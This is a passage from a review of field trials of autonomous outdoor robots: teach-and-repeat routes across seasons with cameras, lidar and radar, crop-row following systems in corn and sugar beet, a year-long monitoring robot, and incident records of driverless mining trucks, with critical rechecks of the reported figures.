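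Gridseth and Barfoot wanted to avoid the intermediate drives. They trained a neural network to find points that stay recognisable as conditions change, and kept conventional geometry for calculating the position. The training data came from the old method, which had already linked images from different hours and seasons to the same taught path. From these links, the network could learn which points matched in two very different images.

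The robot was then taught a 265-metre route at noon on 2 August 2021. It repeated the route 40 times on 3 and 9 August, between 3 a.m. and 10.30 p.m., using headlights in the dark. It needed no human help and was typically 5 cm from the path. On a longer route that included places absent from the training data, it completed all 26 repeats. The older hand-designed features, even with colour-constant images, failed at the start of 11 of these repeats. In total, the robot drove 35.5 km by itself on four routes.

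The 100 percent autonomy rate includes a repeat on which the robot turned too sharply, ended up about 1.5 metres off the path, and recovered by itself. The error was harmless there, but might not be on a ledge or between trees.

These August drives all took place within a week of teaching, so they test changes in light but not in season. To test seasonal change, Gridseth and Barfoot matched recorded images from 3 May to a map from 31 January. Their network found a median of 154 valid points, while three other learned methods found between 4 and 39. They caution that the comparison favours their network, which had trained on other drives of the same route, and say they had yet to run a longer driving test across seasons. *Self-Supervised Feature Learning for Long-Term Metric Visual Localization* (Chen and Barfoot, 2022) later removed the need for known positions in the training data, which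 makes it easier to train such a network for a new site.

Another line of work uses the camera only to correct the robot's heading and measures distance from the wheels' rotation. The robot looks up the stored image for the distance it has driven, compares it with the current one, and turns until the two line up. Boxan and colleagues report that a 2010 system of this kind, by Tomáš Krajník and colleagues, repeated a taught route monthly from October to March, sometimes in snow. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) describes a later version and cites a mathematical proof that position errors shrink both sideways and along the route.

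The camera can correct sideways errors because nearby objects appear shifted when the robot is beside its path, and lining them up steers it back. Errors in distance along the route shrink at corners. If the wheel measurements overstate the distance by a metre, the robot turns a metre early and ends up a metre to the side of the next stretch, where the camera can correct the error. A long straight road has no corners, so the distance error remains uncorrected there.

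Krajnik, Cristoforis and colleagues argue that a robot repeating a taught route needs image features that tolerate changes in season and light, rather than the changes in viewpoint and scale that general-purpose features tolerate.

Systems that worked in one place sometimes failed in another. *Fast and Robust Bio-inspired Teach and Repeat Navigation* (2020) describes a robot that was taught a 550-metre route on an Australian university campus in bright sun and repeated it one month and four months later. It used images of only 57 by 22 pixels, which keep just the broad layout of a scene. Bearnav, a later heading-only system from Krajník's group, failed on the same route when the light differed from the day of teaching. The four-month result is some of the best evidence that a camera robot can drive with an old map, but it does not show that the robot could do so in snow or away from buildings.

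### Lidar repeats between winter and autumn

Lidar does not depend on ambient light, so Baril and colleagues could use it to test the other difficulties of repeating a route outdoors. Between 29 March and 2 April 2021, they taught a robot three routes at Forêt Montmorency and had it repeat them 14 times, covering 18.8 km in rain, snow, hail and darkness. The oldest map was less than four days old. A snowmobile had packed the snow on the two forest trails so that the robot would not get stuck.

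People intervened four times in 18.8 km, once for a flat battery and three times because the robot had lost its position. Baril and colleagues report one intervention per 4.7 km and say this excludes the battery failure, but 4.7 km is 18.8 km divided by four, so the rate must include it. Without the battery failure, the rate is one per 6.3 km.

Settled snow caused the robot more trouble than falling snow. The team found no link between precipitation and accuracy, though they had expected falling snow to disturb the lidar. After a snowfall on 1 April, the robot twice failed to find its position at a cabin in the woods, and on one of those attempts it veered 2.25 metres off the path towards the trees before someone stopped it. It succeeded on the third attempt and completed the route. That evening, on the same route, it lost its position on the trail and hit a tree.

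The team measured the change by calculating the percentage of points in each scan that lay within half a metre of a point in the map. The median fell from 97 percent before the snowfall to 91 percent after it, with a much larger drop at the cabin. The percentage also fell around the garage as ploughs piled up snow, but the robot never got lost there because the building walls still fixed its position. The share of the scene that has changed therefore predicts failure poorly unless one also knows which structures remain.

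Baril and colleagues deliberately did not have the software update its maps during repeats, because snow builds up unevenly on trees, roofs and open ground, and they did not want an automatic update to make the system less reliable. They suggest that a robot could use the overlap measure to decide when its map needs updating.

In autumn 2021, the team returned with maps that were 209 days old. The robot repeated one trail successfully. On the second trail, it again had trouble finding its starting position, and after several attempts it set off and got stuck in a mud pit that had not been a problem on packed snow. On the third route, a forest road, the lidar still located the robot well enough, but forest staff had put concrete blocks on the road, and a person had to drive the robot around them. Baril and colleagues count this route as a success, which is fair for localization but not for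 unattended driving.

In these repeats, the robot used a map made in snow to drive over bare ground. The map already included the trunks and branches above the snow, and apart from the mud, driving conditions were easier than when the robot learned the routes. A robot taught in autumn and sent out in winter has a harder task.

### Four, 44 and 113 days

Norlab and the University of Toronto tried this harder direction in March 2025. The route is about 570 metres long. It starts beside a building, follows a ploughed road, and climbs over a snowbank at a narrow gate onto a forest trail. The trail includes a sharp turn, where the robot had turned in place in November, and returns to the road between two more snowbanks. The team made six attempts on the same day, one with radar and one with lidar for each of its maps from November, January and March.

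For the radar results, the study's text lists the maps as 113, 44 and four days old, while its table lists them as 114, 44 and one day old.

| Map from | Snow depth when taught | Reported autonomy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | none | 84.1% | Abandoned at the sharp turn |
| January | 0.92 m | 91.8% | Nearly the whole route, with a person taking over at the gate |
| March | 1.07 m | 100% | Whole route without help |

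The November score of 84.1 percent is misleading because it evidently covers only the part of the route that the robot attempted. The team gave up after 218 metres of a 577-metre route, so the robot drove itself for at most 38 percent of the whole distance.

The failure began when the robot could not turn as commanded, which had little to do with the age of the map. The robot could turn on the spot in November, when it drove on wheels over bare ground, but not in March, when it drove on tracks over deep snow. The controller relied on the robot turning as commanded, and the localization software used the predicted movement as its starting guess, so a failed turn also produced a poor position estimate. Someone moved the robot back into line with the path, but the radar program did not find its position again. By then, more than a metre of snow had changed the radar image, and the program had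 no good starting guess.

With the January map, the program never lost track of the robot's position while it was driving. A person still had to take over at the gate because drifting snow had made the January path too difficult to drive.

The snowbanks also tilted the robot, which caused problems for the radar, as slopes had in the recordings. A flat radar scan matches the map only if the robot is tilted at about the same angle as during teaching, and new snow changes that angle. Norlab reports such faults even in repeats less than an hour after teaching, so seasonal change is not their only cause.

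The January repeat also shows why a robot's own estimate is a weak measure of how well it drove. The radar program estimated that the robot was typically 15 cm from its path, but satellite positioning put it 77 cm away. Norlab suspects that the satellite reference had shifted between the two visits, since the robot appeared to be consistently about 57 cm to one side. But removing a constant shift of that size would still leave an error of roughly half a metre. A logging fault lost the satellite data for the fully autonomous March repeat, so nobody knows how closely the robot followed its path that time.

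Lidar worked better in the changed surroundings because it measures in three dimensions, so tilting affects it less. But with the November map, the robot lost its position on the ploughed road because the map was made before the snowbanks formed. The team fixed this by deleting every lidar point lower than 1.5 metres above the sensor, or about 2.6 metres above the ground. This removed most of the snow but kept the treetops, which had hardly changed since November. The fix needs tall surroundings and a lidar that can measure them, so it would not work on tundra, where it would delete nearly every point.

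There are no autonomy figures for lidar because the robot's battery ran out and corrupted the logs. Norlab's description still shows that lidar did not solve the whole problem, since only the radar repeat with the March map finished without help. The lidar repeats had the same trouble at the gate and at the sharp turn, where the tracks lacked grip and knowing the robot's position did not help.

Conditions were also easier than an unattended robot would face. The team had flattened the trail with a snowmobile because the controller was not tuned for deep snow and because soft snow drains the battery. In its account of the trial, Norlab concludes that changes in what the robot could drive over were harder to handle than changes in what its sensors measured. The team recommends avoiding sharp turns when teaching a route, and giving the robot some ability to judge the ground ahead and go around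 obstacles.

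## Field trials in crops across growth stages, fields and seasons

In the March 2025 trial in Quebec, the treetops still matched a lidar map made in November. Few features in a field of annual crops last that long. Corn seedlings are shorter than a small robot, but within a couple of months they stand well above it, and their leaves hang across the space between the rows. After the harvest, only bare soil and cut stalks remain. The next year, the farmer may sow a different crop, and the weeds, ruts and bare patches will be in other places. Smaller changes happen throughout the season, as seeds fail to sprout, animals eat young plants near the edge of the field, and wind moves the leaves while a camera films them.

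Vineyards change less because their trunks and posts don't move, but old maps still cause localization problems there. *Collection and Evaluation of a Long-Term 4D Agri-Robotic Dataset* (2022) describes a robot that recorded the same vineyard over several months. In a study of four recording sessions, localization failed when the vineyard's appearance no longer matched the map. The researchers proposed training a network to pick out features that stay stable over time. *ALFRED* (Johnson, Quail and colleagues, 2026) cites later vineyard work in which maps also became less useful as the crop grew.

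Many robots in row crops steer by detecting the nearest rows instead of using a map. This requires only the robot's angle to the row and its sideways position. Odometry alone would not be accurate enough. *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* (2021) reports a test of VINS-Fusion, a program that combines camera and inertial data, in corn rows about 75 cm apart. It tracked the robot's heading, but its position error grew to many times the width of the row. A robot driving down a long row never returns to a place it has seen, so loop closure cannot correct the drift.

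### CropFollow and its successors

Under-canopy robots are small enough to drive between rows of corn or soybean, beneath the leaves. They can measure and spray plants or remove weeds that a drone or tractor could not reach. Leaves and stalks weaken and reflect satellite signals, so the positioning that guides a tractor to within centimetres becomes unreliable under the canopy. Lidar works there, but it cannot directly tell a stalk, which the robot must avoid, from a hanging leaf, which it can push aside.

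CropFollow, the system in the 2021 paper, uses a camera that costs about $30 instead of a $1,500 lidar. A neural network estimates the robot's angle to the row and its position across the lane from each image. A filter combines these estimates with wheel and gyroscope measurements, and a controller steers the robot towards the middle of the lane. The network was trained on images from corn fields in Illinois and Indiana. People drew lines along the rows in these images, and software calculated the correct angle and position from the lines.

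CropFollow's reported average was 485 metres per intervention, against 286 metres for a lidar system. People intervened when the robot crashed into the corn. The project covered about 25 km of field testing, but the 485-metre figure comes from 10 interventions in 4.85 km. The lidar figure comes from late-season corn only, because the early plants were too short for the lidar to detect. On the same late-season stretches, CropFollow averaged 532 metres per intervention, a larger lead over the lidar system. In a separate 600-metre test with sharp curves, weeds and gaps in the rows, it needed three interventions, or one every 200 metres.

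Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating CropFollow++*, replaced the network's two numbers with three points in the image. One is the vanishing point, where the two rows seem to meet in the distance. The other two are where the left and right rows cross the bottom edge. If the vanishing point is *u* pixels to the side of the image centre and the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, the robot's angle to the row is arctan(*u*/*f*). With *f* = 200, an offset of 28 pixels means an angle of about 8 degrees. The bottom points give the robot's sideways position. If the robot is facing straight along the row, and the rows cross the bottom edge 60 pixels to the left of centre and 180 pixels to the right, the robot is a quarter of the way across the lane from the left.

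People can check these points in the image, and the network gives a confidence value that helps detect when leaves are blocking the view. In late-season fields where leaves often blocked the view, CropFollow++ had 13 collisions in about 1.9 km, while the original CropFollow had 33. CropFollow++ also ran for 25 km on robots that plant cover crops.

In *LeCropFollow*, Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues (2026) compared their new system of the same name with CropFollow++ and CROW, a lidar program. They tested all three in a Brazilian corn field with irregular planting, while the corn was flowering and its lower leaves often covered the sensors. Each system made 12 runs along 74.6-metre rows. After a collision, someone put the robot back in the middle of the row and the run continued. LeCropFollow averaged 5.1 collisions per run, CropFollow++ 5.3 and CROW 6.5.

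The table gives all three papers' results as distance per collision. The 2021 rows use the versions with an inertial unit, and the 2026 totals for CropFollow++ and CROW are estimates from the average per run.

| Test | System | Distance | Collisions | Metres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, early season | CropFollow | 1,120 m | 3 | 373 |
| 2021, late season | CropFollow | 3,726 m | 7 | 532 |
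| 2021, late season | Lidar system | 3,726 m | 13 | 287 |
| 2024, late season | CropFollow | about 1,900 m | 33 | 58 |
| 2024, late season | CropFollow++ | about 1,900 m | 13 | 146 |
| 2026, flowering | CropFollow++ | 895 m | about 64 | 14 |
| 2026, flowering | CROW | 895 m | about 78 | 11 |
| 2026, flowering | LeCropFollow | 895 m | 61 | 15 |

CropFollow drove about nine times as far per collision in its own late-season test as it did in 2024, when it was the baseline for its successor, CropFollow++. The distance CropFollow++ drove per collision then fell by a factor of ten between 2024 and 2026, when it was the older system in the comparison. Within each paper, the new system did at least as well as the old one, which suggests that the fields became harder. Comparing only the newest system in each paper would make under-canopy navigation appear to have become 30 times worse in five years.

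Tommaselli and colleagues say that all the methods did noticeably worse than originally reported. They blame rough ground and heavy leaf cover, since fields in earlier work were commonly flatter and more uniform. The trial did not separate these causes from each other or from other possible ones. The robot carried a different camera from the one used in 2021, and the field was on a different continent from the one where CropFollow's training images were taken. Putting the robot back where it had crashed could also lead to several collisions with the same obstacle.

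Rows in a typical 80-acre field are about 400 metres long. At the 2021 rate, a robot would hit the corn slightly less than once per row, and one person might look after several robots. At the 2026 rate, it would hit the corn about 27 times per row. LeCropFollow had at least three collisions in every run, and its longest stretch without one was 38.9 metres, about half the test row.

### Gaps in the row

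Large gaps between plants were the most common cause of failure for CropFollow in 2021, and its training images had included no such gaps. Tommaselli and colleagues report that gaps and similar irregularities also caused about half of CropFollow++'s failures, so they tested their system on a row where the plants on the left were missing or sparse for 8.7 metres. The robot drove past the gap 15 times with each method, sometimes while the corn was flowering and sometimes after the harvest.

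| Method | Crossings without a collision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CropFollow++ | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
| CROW | 8 of 15 | 53.3% |
| LeCropFollow | 14 of 15 | 93.3% |

Tommaselli and colleagues attribute the failures in gaps to how CropFollow++ chooses its three points. For each point, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of 56 by 80 cells in which brighter cells are more likely to contain the point. In a regular row, the heatmap has one small, bright spot. In a gap, the brightness spreads over a large area because there are no plants to indicate where the point is. CropFollow++ takes the brightest cell in both cases, so an unreliable estimate can have the same coordinates as a precise one. The controller then steers by the unreliable estimate as if it were precise, often into the neighbouring row.

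LeCropFollow uses the same image network but passes the whole heatmap to a second network, which can take the spread into account. Up to 20 times a second, LeCropFollow generates 256 possible sequences of steering commands and uses a learned model to predict where each would lead. It scores the results, averages the 48 best sequences and carries out only the first command of that average before planning again. In the gap, this planning produced small steering corrections that kept the robot roughly straight until the plants resumed.

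The team trained this planner in a simple simulation, where rows of plain coloured cylinders represented corn. The image network had not been trained on such cylinders and produced blurry heatmaps, which exposed the planner to uncertain input. The planner then drove in real corn without further training.

The team's own comparisons complicate the explanation about hidden uncertainty, because access to the uncertainty was not enough to improve performance. When they removed the planner but kept the full heatmap, the system did worse than every other version, including CropFollow++. When the planner could look only one step ahead, the system did about as badly as CropFollow++. Tommaselli and colleagues call planning the main source of the gain, but they did not test their planner with the three points alone, so the trial cannot show how much the full heatmap contributed. CROW also crossed the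 gap about half the time without any heatmap, because its lidar could detect plants in neighbouring rows.

LeCropFollow crossed gaps better than CropFollow++, but the two had nearly the same number of collisions in the main trial. Tommaselli and colleagues attributed 29 of LeCropFollow's failures to perception errors or blocked views, compared with 70 for the earlier approach. Since LeCropFollow had at least 61 collisions, more than half must have had physical causes, such as uneven ground, fallen stalks or steering that could not follow the commands. These attributions are somewhat uncertain because the team made them by hand afterwards, partly from how hard the robot was steering before it crashed, and the systems steer differently.

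LeCropFollow also made 12 runs after the harvest, when the field had bare soil and cut stalks. It averaged 4.8 collisions per run, compared with 5.1 during flowering. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.62), which the team took as a sign that the system was not tied to one appearance of the field. But with so few runs, the data are consistent with anything from about 1.7 fewer collisions per run after the harvest to 1.1 more, so they do not show that performance was equal. Both sets of runs also came late in the season, with no young corn.

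### Accuracy in sugar beet

Robots that drive above low crops have more room and a clearer view. *A Vision-Based Navigation System for Arable Fields* (de Silva, Cielniak and Gao, 2023) tested one in a commercial sugar beet field. The robot followed ten rows, 2.25 km in all, once when the plants had at most four leaves and again when they had at least six. The rows included curves, weeds, tractor tracks and missing plants.

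The reported median distance from the row was 3.3 cm, and the results hardly differed between the two growth stages. However, four times in 4.5 km the robot left its row completely and headed for the next one, and a person had to drive it back. In one case, a wheel got stuck in a pothole left by a large rock. In the other three, plants were missing or stunted over such a long stretch that the software mistook the neighbouring row for the correct one.

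De Silva and colleagues excluded these four episodes from their accuracy figures and say that including them would have made a negligible difference. That may be true of a median over 4.5 km, since the robot spent little of that distance outside its row, but it doesn't make the median a good measure of reliability. A farmer would care more that the robot needed rescuing once every 1.1 km, because a robot that changes rows can crush plants and leave part of the field untreated.

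The exclusion also affects a comparison within the study. De Silva and colleagues found an error of 3.4 cm in rows with missing plants, lower than in curved rows, and concluded that missing plants had no significant influence on performance. But missing or stunted plants caused three of the four departures, and the calculation left those out. The result therefore shows only that the robot stayed accurate near gaps as long as it did not lose the row.

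Turning at the end of a row was less reliable and succeeded in about 10 of 18 attempts. The robot had to leave the row, turn 90 degrees, drive to the next row and turn again, using wheel odometry for most of the manoeuvre. The wheels slipped on the uneven ground at the edge of the field, so the robot sometimes skipped a row or returned to the one it had just left. The team tested whole-field coverage only in simulation, because tractors usually sow a few rows around the perimeter of real fields and the robot would have driven over them while turning.

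Tracking several crop rows at once can help a robot stay on course when plants are missing from one row, because it can still follow the others. Ahmadi, Halstead and McCool (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Visual Navigation in Arable Fields*, used a robot wide enough to straddle two or three rows. Their software finds green areas in the image, marks the centre of each plant and fits lines through the centres. The robot drove through beans, potatoes, coriander, sugar beet and lemon balm without anyone taking over, and stayed 3.8 cm from the correct line on average. The average was 8.4 cm in the sugar beet, which was young and had not all sprouted.

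Ahmadi and colleagues' real-world tests covered only 37 to 69 metres per crop, or 252 metres in total, although they describe the method as suitable for many crops and growth stages. At the rate of departures in de Silva and colleagues' trial, a robot would usually cover such a distance without a failure. Ahmadi and colleagues also adjusted some settings during the tests. They expect trouble when weeds are about as numerous as crop plants, or when leaves close over the ground and hide the lanes. Many crops normally reach closed leaf cover, so a robot that depends on visible soil would have to stop work for part of the season.

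### Recognising rows at another growth stage

Field trials combine the effects of recognition, steering and rough ground, but tests on labelled images can isolate recognition. The 2021 CropFollow study compared a network trained on early-season corn, another trained on late-season corn and a third trained on both. Each single-stage network did poorly on the other stage, and the network trained on both was the most accurate over the whole season. Labelling images from many different drives also helped more than labelling many images from a few drives, probably because successive frames from one drive show nearly the same plants in the same light.

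Networks trained on corn gave good estimates on soybean images without any soybean labels, although the team did not test this on a driving robot. Images of a new species can apparently resemble the training data more closely than images of the original species taken two months later.

*AdaCropFollow* describes a method that lets a robot adjust to a new growth stage without new labels. Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues trained a network on 6,733 images of early-season corn, then tested it in three late-season corn settings and an orchard. The robot first collects up to 1,000 unlabelled images at the new site, which takes less than a minute of driving. The early-season network marks the three row points in each image, and the software keeps only the images in which the points fit prior knowledge of the field.

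The main check uses the distance between the rows. In a level view straight along the row, the rows should cross the bottom of the image

*w* = *D*(*H* − *c*) / *h*

pixels apart, where *D* is the real distance between rows, *h* is the height of the camera, *H* is the height of the image in pixels and *c* is the vertical position of its optical centre. For rows 75 cm apart, a camera 35 cm above the ground and an image 224 pixels high with its optical centre in the middle, *w* is 240 pixels. The software accepts widths within 25 percent of the expected value, so it would discard an image in which the rows appeared 120 pixels apart. It also checks that the vanishing point is at a plausible height and that the robot's apparent position lies within its normal range. It then corrects the accepted points to fit the geometry exactly and trains the network on them. After five rounds, the network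 can usually handle images that it got wrong at the start.

The next table compares this method with a CropFollow++ network also trained only on early-season corn. Position error is given as a fraction of the distance between rows.

| Test site | Angle error, not adapted | Angle error, adapted | Position error, not adapted | Position error, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late corn 1 | 6.8° | 1.5° | 26% | 8% |
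| Late corn 2 | 6.5° | 1.5° | 18% | 5% |
| Late corn 3 | 3.3° | 1.9° | 23% | 8% |
| Orchard | 10.6° | 1.9° | 45% | 9% |

The unadapted position estimates were nearly useless. In corn rows 75 cm apart, their error was 13 to 20 cm. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of 25 percent of the row spacing, or about 19 cm, if the robot were equally likely to be anywhere between the rows. Adaptation reduced the error to 4 to 6 cm.

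Some of the improvement comes from a different image network. AdaCropFollow uses DINOv3, a large general-purpose network already trained on a huge variety of images, and trains only a small part on top of it. For comparison, AdaCropFollow also repeats the adaptation with the older kind of network used in CropFollow++. Switching from that network to DINOv3 reduced the remaining error by more than 90 percent in the orchard but by only 10 to 28 percent in corn, where most of the gain probably came from adaptation.

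The geometric check also mattered. A simpler method, which trains on the images the network is most confident about, left a position error of 21 percent at the first corn site. A network in unfamiliar conditions can be confident but wrong, and training on its mistakes does not correct them. In the orchard, however, another simple method had a lower position error than AdaCropFollow, perhaps because the ground and the tree rows were easy to tell apart.

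As few as 200 images were enough for adaptation at three of the four sites, and 400 at the other. With 1,000 images, adaptation took about five minutes on a computer small enough for the robot to carry. People labelled 100 images per site, but only to measure the results. The method needs some correct estimates to begin with, and the check assumes straight rows. The test images came from other parts of the same drives as the images used for adaptation, so the results don't show how long an adaptation would last as the corn kept growing.

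The robot also did not drive with the adapted network, and lower image error does not always mean fewer collisions. CropFollow was tested in one corn row with networks trained on 100, 1,000 and 20,986 images. The average angle error was 6.3 degrees for the smallest training set and 2.0 degrees for the largest, yet all three networks drove the row without intervention when they processed 22 images per second with help from an inertial unit. At 2.3 images per second, the network trained on 100 images failed, while the other two still completed the row. Frequent corrections can make up for a fairly inaccurate network, at least in an ordinary row.

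The way researchers split their images between training and testing can also make a network look more adaptable than it is. In *CA-Cut*, Mamo and Choi (2025) covered random patches of the training images, mostly near the crop rows, to teach the network to cope with hidden plants. This reduced the average error in the three row points by 37 percent, from 31.4 to 19.8 pixels. But the 1,030 labelled images came from five recordings, and the team trained on the first 80 percent of each recording and tested on the rest. The network had therefore already seen the same field at the same growth stage. The result is good evidence that the method helps when leaves block the camera, but it gives little indication of how the network would perform in a new field or another year. Holding back one whole recording at a time for testing would have been stricter.

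Row-following is also an easier recognition problem than weeding. A weeding robot has to decide whether each plant is crop or weed, and both change shape as they grow. Row spacing can help identify weeds between the rows, but not those among the crop plants. AdaCropFollow's way of finding reliable training images without human labels would therefore only partly work for weeding. A robot that follows rows well in a new field may still be unable to recognise the weeds there.

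### Monitoring the same plants for a year

Testing a robot throughout a season requires a machine that is ready to work on the right days, and so does crop research. Johnson and colleagues explain that field measurements can improve computer forecasts of crop growth, but the most informative growth stages may last only a few days. In a comparison of 27 modelling groups, the best model's predictions of when wheat would reach a given stage were off by about three days on average. Researchers therefore can't rely on a single visit planned in advance and have to send the robot out repeatedly around the expected date.

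The robot ALFRED is a wheeled base with an arm that moves sensors around the plants. From June 2025 to May 2026, it surveyed a forest beside a university campus in Edinburgh every month. It made 528 passes on 29 days and missed no scheduled survey, even though its batteries deteriorated and the team rebuilt it for other experiments during the year. Each switch between versions took about six hours. This record is evidence that the machine was dependable and easy to repair, whereas the Quebec team had battery failures and missing runs. We can't conclude from it that navigation software could have coped with the seasons.

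The study is also indirect evidence about farming, because the team had no access to farmland. They used the forest as a substitute and ran the crop-row experiments with artificial plants set out in a field. Artificial plants let researchers test whether a robot can follow a planned path and measure leaves, but they do not grow, wilt or close over the row.

Rebuilding the robot also caused a problem, because its software relies on a digital description of where each sensor and part is. Johnson and colleagues found that swapping parts was only as dependable as this description. If someone moves a lidar without updating the file, the software will put every measurement from it in slightly the wrong place, even if the plants have not changed.

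## Operating and incident records of commercial machines in mines and on farms

Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines also depend on a digital description, in their case of the whole mine's roads, junctions, loading areas and dumps. They are among the longest-running outdoor robot fleets. Komatsu, which brought the first commercial system to market in 2008, has put 1,000 of its largest driverless trucks into service, and its customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material with the system (Komatsu, 2026). Caterpillar had 100 driverless trucks running in 2017 and 690 at the end of 2024, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025), and 827 in 2025, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Cat's 2025 reports highlight AI push, automation growth and slow safety results*. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western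 Australia, a converted fleet of 78 driverless trucks has moved over 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026).

Heavy Equipment Guide's *Komatsu surpasses 10 billion tonnes of material autonomously hauled* reports that ten Komatsu trucks had each driven themselves for 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years of running day and night. Komatsu's customers were then moving over six million tonnes a day with just over 750 trucks, or roughly 8,000 tonnes per truck. A truck that carries 290 tonnes would need about 28 loads a day to move that much.

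Figures of this size show that the trucks keep working, but not how much of this is due to the trucks and how much to the mine around them.

### How a mine prepares the way

Workers survey the roads, earth banks and dumping areas and build a virtual model of the mine, with lanes for the trucks to follow. A control system gives each truck a job, such as collecting a load from an excavator, and reserves the next stretch of road for it, so other driverless trucks have to wait until that stretch is free. The truck follows its lane by satellite positioning, which suits an open pit because no branches block the sky, and uses lidar and other sensors to detect objects in its way.

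People still drive water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles among the trucks. Each of these vehicles carries equipment that broadcasts its position and a screen that shows the driver where nearby trucks are about to go. The control system projects a safety bubble around each vehicle, and a truck slows or stops if its path would cross one. A vehicle without the equipment needs an escort that has it. People who need to work in a loading area can first lock it electronically to keep the trucks out.

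Trucks respond to most problems by stopping. They brake when they lose their network connection, leave their lane or detect an object ahead.

Together, these rules set the trucks' operating limits, the conditions in which they are approved to work without a human driving them. A mining company can flatten its roads, decide who may use them and redraw the map whenever the pit changes shape, while a research team in a forest has to cope with whatever the weather does to the trail. According to the trade magazine MINE, haulage has suited automation better than drilling, blasting or maintenance because trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled environment.

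### Slippery roads

Australia had 706 of the world's 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, and Western Australia's mining regulator publishes short summaries of reported incidents. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) found detailed incident records only in Australia, although they also looked in other countries. They counted 53 incidents involving driverless haul trucks in the Western Australian database between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common kind, with 18 incidents, a person drove a vehicle into a truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. Ten incidents were slides on wet roads, and another ten came from faulty mechanical or electrical parts.

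The water on the roads comes from rain or from water carts, which spray the surface to keep dust down. *On the road with RST*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, notes that driverless trucks sometimes mistake dust for an obstacle and stop. But spraying too much water makes the road slippery.

In July 2017, an empty truck was driving down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. It braked to 9 km/h and stayed in its lane for a few seconds, then drifted out, which triggered emergency braking. The truck slid sideways into an earth bank. Investigators found that someone had overwatered the ramp and that the truck had operated as designed. If so, the design contributed to the accident, because emergency braking only works if the tyres grip the road. In a similar case in 2016, a truck braked heavily on a freshly watered road, slid about 20 metres and stopped four metres outside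 its lane. In 2018, a truck slid from a wet part of a ramp onto a dry part, turned through about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side.

Human drivers see the rain, slow down and warn each other over the radio. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) explain in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* that driverless trucks cannot see that a road is wet. They rely on traction control, and on people to notice the water and set a lower speed limit in the control system. The control room cannot see the road surface directly either, so somebody in the pit has to report it. This safeguard depends on how quickly people react, and the weather can change before they do.

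In March 2019, an empty driverless truck at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine owned by BHP, lost traction during heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. Nobody was in either truck. BHP blamed a fast-moving weather system, and the state's director of mine safety described the same sequence of events in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. In February 2020, again after rain, one driverless truck hit the back of another on a ramp.

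### Wrong maps and lost connections

A truck can also have an accident when the control system's map differs from the real mine. One night in August 2014, a controller at Jimblebar directed a truck to turn right at a junction and loop round to an excavator. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told other drivers about it. A water cart was coming the other way. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time, and the two collided. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* records minor injuries to the water cart's driver. A screen in the cart showed the truck's intended path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path.

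In this case the digital map showed a change before it had happened on the ground, but more often the map is out of date. Pascoe and colleagues describe trucks that reversed over earth banks missing from the survey, and trucks that followed dumping plans based on the wrong survey. Trucks sent to a full dumping area would also try to back over material that earlier trucks had tipped. Drilling machines depend on the same kind of data. In 2018, a driverless drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working because someone had entered the wrong boundary. It stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill.

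Losing the network can be dangerous even though the trucks respond by stopping. At Jimblebar, the sudden stops often carried trucks out of their lanes. Restarting is also risky. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a Western Australian mine failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff assumed both had lost their connection and sent two workers to drive them away by hand. Meanwhile, other staff were deactivating the vehicles in the area that had lost their connection. When they deactivated the last one, its safety bubble disappeared, and the two trucks sounded their horns and drove off just as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

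*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (DMIRS, 2021), from the state's mining regulator, explains that the two trucks had never lost their connection. They had stopped because of the bubbles around nearby vehicles that had lost theirs. The workers did not notice the indicator lights showing which mode the trucks were in. Haight and Burgess-Limerick use the case as an example of danger arising while every system works as designed. That may be true of the trucks' software, but the trailer had failed, the network had little backup, and the trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard.

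The cause of a collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019 is less clear. A driverless truck stopped after losing its connection. According to a press report that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it when the connection returned, and it stayed still before reversing into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the accident did not result from any failure of the autonomous system, while Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some kind of error involving the wireless link. Neither explanation shows why the truck drove into something it had already detected. At Jimblebar, trucks sometimes detected an earth bank and then reversed over it after a person overrode the warning. It is unclear whether anyone overrode a warning at Christmas Creek, so the collision is weak evidence about lost connections in general.

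### Manned and driverless trucks at one mine

Pascoe and colleagues analysed 998 truck incidents from the financial years 2014 to 2018 at a mine that was replacing its manned trucks with driverless ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as Jimblebar. Manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours of driving, and driverless trucks had 866, which is about 11 percent fewer. These rates imply about 585,000 hours of manned driving and 499,000 hours of driverless operation. Dividing the paper's counts by those hours gives a rate for each kind of incident:

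| Incidents per million hours | Manned trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded incidents | 968 | 866 |
| Injury to a driver or technician | 233 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 231 | 64 |
| Failure to give way to another haul truck | 127 | 0 |
| Slide (manned) or lane breach (driverless) | 34 | 381 |
| Detection of a possible collision with a machine | – | 271 |

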